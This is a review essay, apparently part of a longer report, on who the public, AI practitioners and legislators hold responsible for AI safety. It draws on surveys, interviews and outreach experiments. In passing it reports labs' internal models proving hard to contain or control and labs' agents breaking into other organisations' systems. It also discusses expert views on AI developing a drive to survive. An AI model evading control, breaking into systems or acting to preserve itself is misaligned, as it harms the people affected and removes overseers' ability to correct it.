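Critics often say that describing AI in human-like language, such as writing that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", can shift blame from its makers to the machine. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 718 Americans. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. For each subject, half the readers got a version full of human-like language and half got the same content without it.

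Before and after reading, participants considered short cases of harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Hou and colleagues found that the human-like wording made no meaningful difference to the rankings. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, moderately favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect. Because the experiment took place in a single sitting, it can't rule out a slow effect from years of reading about machines that think.

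Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. But their rankings of how responsible users and developers are hardly changed. For users, the data were nearly five times as likely under the hypothesis of no change as under the hypothesis of a change.

The loss of confidence in testing is a concern for campaigners, because people who doubt that tests work have less reason to demand them. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the apparent loss may have arisen because the later questions drew more sceptical answers.

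These rankings concern blame for something that has already gone wrong, and governments were not among the options. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to varying who is responsible for safety. It was the second of three surveys run between July 2022 and March 2023. Its 2,931 American participants each read one of 12 short messages about AI or no message.

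Two of the messages differed mainly in whom they made responsible for protecting the public from biased AI. One said that society was failing in a collective responsibility, and asked readers to call for regulation and demand more openness from companies. The other said that the government was failing in its responsibility and must require this openness by law. Only the first gave readers something to do. Of the messages in these studies, this pair comes closest to the contrast between the two invented stories about the AI company and the inspector.

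The FrameWorks experiment can't settle much about stories of AI's future, because its messages were about bias and its survey asked for opinions immediately. It also compared each message with reading nothing, but didn't compare the two messages directly. If the 13 groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, so a comparison of two groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. That is nearly the average effect of a fear appeal (0.29), and two similar paragraphs are likely to differ by much less.

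Polls can show what people believe before a campaigner reaches them, but not what effect a message has. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2026) reported in May, 54 per cent said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51 per cent said the federal government should, and 39 per cent said state governments should. People could give more than one answer, so many of them want the responsibility shared. In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, men and voters over 65 preferred Congress to take control, while women and younger voters preferred the industry to monitor its own products. Only 11 per cent wanted the president to take control.

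Whom people hold responsible also depends on the harm. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March survey in which people ranked four parties by how responsible they were for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12 per cent ranked the platform that carried the content as most responsible.

People doubt the government and the companies to which they assign responsibility for AI safety. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities of every age group and education level doubted that government policy would do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026)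 found that 43 per cent of Americans think rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9 per cent think they would mainly protect the public. In the same survey, 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

A person who wants the government to block dangerous systems but doubts that it will might start campaigning or might give up on politics. The polls don't show which is more common. One woman in the Engagious groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives there accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures, such as a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis, to "more regulation". Both groups seem to need a reason to want a rule and a reason to think it would work.

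The preference for putting government rather than tech firms in charge of AI rules is weaker than it looks in some polls. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation was randomly assigned to put safety or innovation first, to put government or tech firms in charge, and to be national or international. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, but chose rules that put government in charge only about 3 points more often than rules that put firms in charge. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

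People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the US, where people had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. This is awkward for anyone who hopes voters will push for a treaty to slow down AI, because such a treaty needs those two countries most. But people were judging AI in workplaces, policing and war, and they might answer differently about superintelligence.

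### Telling people the future is fixed

An account of the future can describe AI as unstoppable, as Amodei did when he called its arrival inevitable, or it can describe disaster as unstoppable. Either kind of account might persuade listeners that their actions don't matter, but there is very little direct evidence that either does.

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) uses the term "AI resignation" for young people's experience of AI as an inevitable and overpowering force, and their loss of the sense that they can influence the future. Because the paper is descriptive rather than experimental, it doesn't establish whether hearing AI called inevitable makes young people feel powerless, or whether those who already feel powerless find the claim convincing.

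ScienceBlog reports experiments on beliefs about AI and jobs by a team that included the researcher Granulo. He concludes that people's beliefs about AI are not fixed, and thinks communicators could change them by explaining that democratic choices can shape AI's path and its effect on work. That is encouraging for accounts of AI's future that leave the outcome open. But believing that voters could influence AI is a kind of collective efficacy, and people who believe it won't necessarily take part themselves, for example by going to a meeting.

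The most direct test, described in *Wired to fail?* (2026), concerns climate change. Participants read a text presenting the popular explanation that people fail to act because evolution left them unable to respond to distant and abstract threats, a text about successful climate campaigns, or something unrelated. The researchers then measured their fatalism, among other things. The conference abstract describes this plan but reports no results.

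The same design would suit AI well, because Trippenbach and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the failure of extinction messages. Campaigners who hear that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the danger may stop trying to reach those people. Engagious found that participants could take catastrophe seriously after hearing about a real incident, which is some reason to doubt that human psychology is the obstacle.

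### From opinions to signatures

Only one large experiment on AI messages has tracked whether people took a real political action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician about AI, automation and the economy, and a control group read none. The politician promised to promote the technology in the optimistic speech, to protect workers in the pessimistic one, and to do both in the balanced one.

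Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the changes in percentage points after each speech.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3 |
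| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic speech made people want politicians to act, but didn't make them more willing to sign a petition asking for it. The balanced speech made people want more intervention but less willing to sign. The petition may have seemed unnecessary because a politician had just promised to look after everyone. That would fit the research on reassurance, but the pessimistic speech also contained a promise and didn't reduce willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues found that the fall came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effects on work. These people may just have become less sure what to ask for.

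At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link and sign. About 43 per cent of the whole sample had said they would, but about 3 per cent did. Signing meant leaving the survey and giving a name in public, though this is still less trouble than going to a march. Because of this gap, every result in this field that relies on what people say they will do should be treated as a large overestimate of what they will do.

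Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures on Change.org to the speeches, so they can't tell whether any speech changed what people did. A couple of months later they surveyed 2,991 participants again, and the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on the policies people wanted. Much had happened in between, including an American presidential election. The speeches were about jobs and the economy, and people heard them almost two years before Coxon's resignation, when AI was a less prominent political subject.

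No published experiment seems to have both changed who a story makes responsible and measured what people do over several months, the two things that matter most for future narratives. FrameWorks varied the responsible party but measured only people's immediate opinions. Battiston and colleagues followed up after two months, but they varied how optimistic a speech was.

A researcher could fill the gap by giving participants the same forecast with one of four endings: the labs have the problem under control, a government agency does, the work depends on people like the reader, or nobody can do anything. The researcher would then count the participants' letters, donations and attendance at meetings for six months.

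The experiment would have to be large, because few people act. Suppose 3 per cent of those who read one ending sign a petition, and 4 per cent of those who read another. The number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which comes to roughly 5,300. If the researcher relies on a second survey and only a quarter of people return, as in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, each group has to start with about 21,000.

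A campaign group could run this kind of experiment more cheaply, without a second survey. It could randomly assign new subscribers to different versions of its first newsletter, then count how many in each group later write to a representative or attend an event. Its subscribers would already be interested in AI, so the results would apply to the people campaigners are trying to keep involved rather than to the whole public.

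## What leads researchers and policymakers to take on safety work

Members of the public who worry about AI can usually only ask engineers, researchers and legislators to act, so it matters whether those people think the job is theirs. Social scientists have interviewed AI engineers about this in some depth. Most of that work is about bias, privacy and misuse, which companies group as "responsible AI", and hardly any is about losing control of a powerful system. There is much less research on legislators and AI.

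### The next person along

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open source projects. Nearly all accepted that AI systems can do harm, but they tended to think that preventing it was the job of someone else, almost always outside their own team.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of building a large program from self-contained parts. Programmers can use a part without knowing how it works inside, which saves time and lets people specialise. AI developers work the same way. A power plant's surveillance system, for example, may begin as a method that a university published. An open source project turns the method into a free model, and a contractor trains the model on footage from the plant's cameras. Each group can regard its part as finished and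 harmless.

People at every stage reasoned like this. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared the job to making machinery that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a machine translation demo did not think it was his job to deal with bias. He assumed the next engineer would know about the problem and the client who launched the service had final responsibility. The technical lead at a virtual reality company with defence customers was much closer to the product's users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

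So people don't pass the question down the chain to somebody who will answer it. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment couldn't find out whether another listener had gone for help. The translation engineer could have asked the client whether anyone there was checking for bias, but he assumed someone was.

When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in government. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds it across chains of AI companies, where it creates a "nobody's fault" environment, and *No One to Blame* (2026) finds it between teams and levels of management within one organisation.

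Frontier labs differ in that they train, test and sell their own models and hand over less to other companies. Their work still passes between teams, and outside developers build products on the result. Modularity could have the same effect in these labs, but Widder and Nafus mostly studied people in longer supply chains. Interviews also show how people explain themselves, not how often they act on those explanations.

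### Law, employers and clients

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, split equally between universities, government and companies. They passed responsibility upwards as well as downwards. One said that an organisation's main question is whether something is legal, and that whether it is ethical is "nice to think about". Another had great confidence in the company's ethical motto but couldn't remember what it stood for. A third interviewee said that advisers could make recommendations, but the client ultimately made the decision. Once a product was in use, some also assigned part of the responsibility to its users, or to the system itself because it kept learning.

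Practitioners kept a share of the responsibility for themselves because nobody above them understood the technology. One said that somebody always gave them a task but nobody told them how to carry it out. How they do it can matter a great deal, because an engineer decides which errors to tolerate and when a system is good enough. One academic described making something only "a bit better" because there was just an afternoon to spend on it. The client has the power to make these decisions but doesn't know they exist, and the engineer assumes the client has already made them.

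Some practitioners wanted the law to settle such questions. One said that a regulation lets a chief executive adopt a moral principle without having to defend it to shareholders. This is an argument for AI safety laws even if regulators rarely fine anyone, because a safety team can cite the law when it asks for money or time.

In a small Finnish study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful, but that their development practices did not do so. The researchers concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. The experience of one interviewee, who developed a medical system, supports the first half of that conclusion but partly contradicts the second. This developer said that because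 the rules were so strict, the team thought about ethics "even less".

One developer's remark can't establish a general effect, but such an effect is plausible. A law gets people to do the tasks it lists, and they may then stop looking for other problems. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would guard against this if auditors also asked staff what worried them most, even if the company's safety framework didn't cover it.

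### Leaving the choice to others

The arrival of ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made responsibility any clearer to people in the industry. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is based on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. Asked who was responsible for the harm AI does to society, participants most often blamed the data. A salesperson said nobody understood the whole of an AI system because it was "bits on bits on bits on bits". Some developers disagreed and thought that only people like themselves knew enough to fix the faults. One told his peers that they could not shut their eyes and say "data in, data out".

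Anthis and colleagues also asked about trade-offs, such as accuracy versus fairness. Some participants denied that any existed. Those who acknowledged them consistently said that other people or institutions should decide. One expected companies to recruit people from outside the field to make these decisions. Even a participant with a senior job in AI policy saw his role as telling organisations that their goals conflicted and then letting them choose. He would not hold either choice against them.

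One participant did take responsibility for a decision. When a government offered his company a project to automate the award of university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea, although his company would have gained from the work. He was in a position to refuse, and he knew what the system would be used for and who would suffer if it went wrong. Most of the engineers in these studies lacked at least one of these advantages.

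### What people were missing

The people Widder and Nafus interviewed often cited practical obstacles to doing more, most of which a manager could remove.

| What was missing | What happened |
|---|---|
| Role | A researcher who talked to customers thought he could add something to a product's ethics assessment, but engineers filled it in and it wasn't his role |
| Time | One participant had no hours set aside for responsible AI, and nobody senior had told him to worry about it |
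| Authority | Executives cancelled two of a team's contracts over ethical concerns, and a team member who agreed with them regretted having no way to take part |
| Information | One participant couldn't say whether the US Army was using the software he or she worked on |

The status of safety work also affects whether people take it on. Teams often gave contractors the ethics paperwork, such as model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails. One woman felt stuck with "release steps", the administrative jobs that nobody else wanted. A company can therefore assign safety work to a named person and still have it done badly if everyone knows that other work leads to promotion.

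People who accepted responsibility had usually had contact with someone the system might affect. An engineer found it hard to disown military uses of AI when friends asked about them. A team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked about how it made them feel, which led them to discuss its risks more openly.

In the clearest case, a client asked a team that normally automated quality control in factories to track "objects" in video from a garment factory. A developer on the team watched the footage, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. None of her colleagues wanted the project either, and they gave it a low priority until the client went away.

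Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to look at the footage. Her team ended its part in the project by stalling, so the client never had to answer the objection and could take the work elsewhere. Other engineers acted more openly. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn a tool for finding faces into one for identifying people. Anyone determined could still build such a system, but it would take more work.

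### Permission to object

Employees may stay quiet even when they have noticed a harm. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) asked three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, to play a card game about AI. Players paired an invented product, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or event, such as a blind customer or a plague of locusts, and discussed what could go wrong. In interviews afterwards, they compared the game with their usual discussions of ethics.

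Widder and colleagues found that people's willingness to raise a concern depended on who held power in the group and on whether the concern seemed to be "in scope". Official principles can discourage people from raising an issue that isn't listed, because it looks like a private opinion. But earlier research that Widder and colleagues cite found that some employees feared looking like troublemakers if they pressed for fairness, and that a checklist could make it legitimate to ask. A frontier lab's safety framework probably has both effects. An engineer who finds that a model helps with biological weapons can point to the relevant threshold, but one who thinks the company is moving too fast has nothing in the framework to point to.

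The game broadened the conversations but seemed unlikely to change any product. Widder and colleagues thought it might be more useful for helping critical employees find one another. Employees can have power together that none of them has alone. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis call this a "neat and tidy anomaly", and corporations are rarely so responsive. But it is one of the few cases where a large group of AI workers took on responsibility together and got what they asked for.

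### Stories about one's own system

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether concrete harms can interest people who don't care about responsible AI. They first observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation that had done most of what experts recommend. Its governance team had written templates and had trained and coached data scientists, who mostly ignored all of this. When asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Another said she would use the templates only if managers made her, and one team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients.

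Nahar and colleagues concluded that the data scientists needed motivation more than better forms. News reports about biased hiring or policing didn't help, because the data scientists had heard many such stories and thought them irrelevant to their own work. So the researchers used a language model to write short stories about harm from each practitioner's own project, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, software that schedules repairs keeps putting off maintenance of a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then traps David, a disabled employee who depends on it, for hours.

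Nahar and colleagues ran the experiment with 29 practitioners. They advertised it as research on evaluating AI and screened out volunteers who were very keen on responsible AI. Each participant first looked for one type of unfairness in their own project without help, then looked for another type after seeing either the vivid stories or ordinary ones that a model had written from a simple prompt.

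| Group | Minutes spent without stories | Minutes spent with stories | New categories of harm found with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on AI that writes code, had called the subject irrelevant to their field and found no harms in two minutes. After reading the vivid stories, this participant still thought them implausible but admitted that code-writing AI could work worse for programmers who don't use English. The five participants who already championed responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story, so vivid stories seem most useful for reaching everyone else.

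The difference in time is large, but participants spent some of the extra minutes reading and thinking about the stories. The new categories are better evidence, though a story about an unfamiliar harm partly gives the reader the answer. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything. Of the nine who replied, the six who had read vivid stories described changes such as stricter checks on their data, and the other three had made no specific change. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, so this is only weak evidence that the effect lasted.

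Invented stories also risk exaggeration. The vivid ones were sometimes too dramatic, and by the researchers' ratings 89 per cent of them were relevant, compared with 98 per cent of the ordinary ones. An engineer who catches a safety team exaggerating may not listen the next time. Frontier labs can instead use the real incidents in which their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. For example, an engineer who designs training environments could read how a flaw in a similar environment contributed to one of these incidents.

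### What AI experts believe about catastrophe

The interviews concern familiar harms, which few engineers deny. Experts also disagree about whether there is any catastrophic risk to be responsible for. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, along with industry engineers and a few safety researchers. About 10 per cent of those invited took part.

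The people Field surveyed fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always turn it off and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop its own drive to survive. People in the first cluster also wanted artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research, to arrive sooner.

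Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But the three quarters of experts whom a headline might describe as concerned include many who see no emergency. Agreeing that "researchers should be concerned" also doesn't commit anyone to act, just as all six of Vakkuri's interviewees valued ethics without practising it.

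Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Among people who knew a lot about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

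The links are weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation may also be reversed, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through the fellowship that funded the survey.

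Field's own experiment gives some evidence that reading the arguments isn't enough to persuade people. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

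Only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. The average fear appeal studied by Tannenbaum and colleagues would move people by about a third of that. The results suggest that one short passage doesn't greatly change experts' views. Field didn't test the effect of a month of reading, or of a month of working with a misbehaving model.

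### Doubts inside the labs

Reporting on the frontier labs suggests that experience may be more persuasive. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop.

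The report isn't a survey, so it can't show what share of employees have these doubts, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the people it describes have seen how the models behave, whereas most of Field's respondents had to judge advanced AI from a distance. The garment developer, who had watched the footage, differed in the same way from colleagues who had only read the client's description.

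Employees with doubts may act on them in different ways. Coxon resigned over the danger, while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic to work on it. Axios described staff at the labs debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect customers but, as Anthropic pointed out, would not make the models safe. An employee who lacks the authority to stop a release or a training run can only try to persuade someone who has it, as OpenAI's researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra.

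### Getting a legislator's attention

The main experiment on legislators and AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some emails offered a story about AI, some offered expert information, and others only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links or signed up for a webinar. The stories attracted about as much interest as the expert information, and both attracted more than the plain description.

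This result gives reason to doubt that stories are for the public and legislators want only facts. It also fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that a concrete case can hold a professional's attention. But a click measures only attention, the lowest level of engagement, and an aide may have made it. The experiment doesn't show that any legislator went on to write a bill, and it took place before AI became a major political subject.

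Legislators also need to think that voters care, and they often misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared American state politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with surveys of residents. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. The questions didn't cover AI, but a politician who makes the same mistake about AI would underestimate support for regulating it.

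Correcting legislators' mistakes about what their constituents think can change how they vote. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Kalla and Porter offered 2,346 legislators an online summary of opinion in their districts, in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), only 11 per cent looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. The New Mexico results were probably more useful because they concerned a vote that was about to happen. People campaigning on AI policy who have a district poll should therefore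 deliver it in the week of the vote.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets the rules it wants when voters pay little attention to an issue, because legislators rely on its expertise, and that it loses much of this advantage when the issue becomes prominent. Public attention doesn't determine the response, however. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation made AI risk a national subject, the White House produced an accord that relied on the companies to police themselves. A burst of attention is more useful to campaigners who already have a bill for legislators to support.

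Campaigners have also begun to brief politicians directly about extinction. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Publicly backing such a call is a real action, and it is riskier for a politician than clicking on a link. But the effect of the briefings is unclear, because they were not randomly assigned and politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic.

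Researchers could measure a campaign's effect on legislators more easily than a change in engineers. Companies keep most of their decisions about training and testing secret, and Nahar and colleagues had to rely on what people told them two months later. A legislator's votes, bills and questions to ministers stay public for years. A campaign group that can't meet every legislator at once could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare their records with those of the other legislators a year later.
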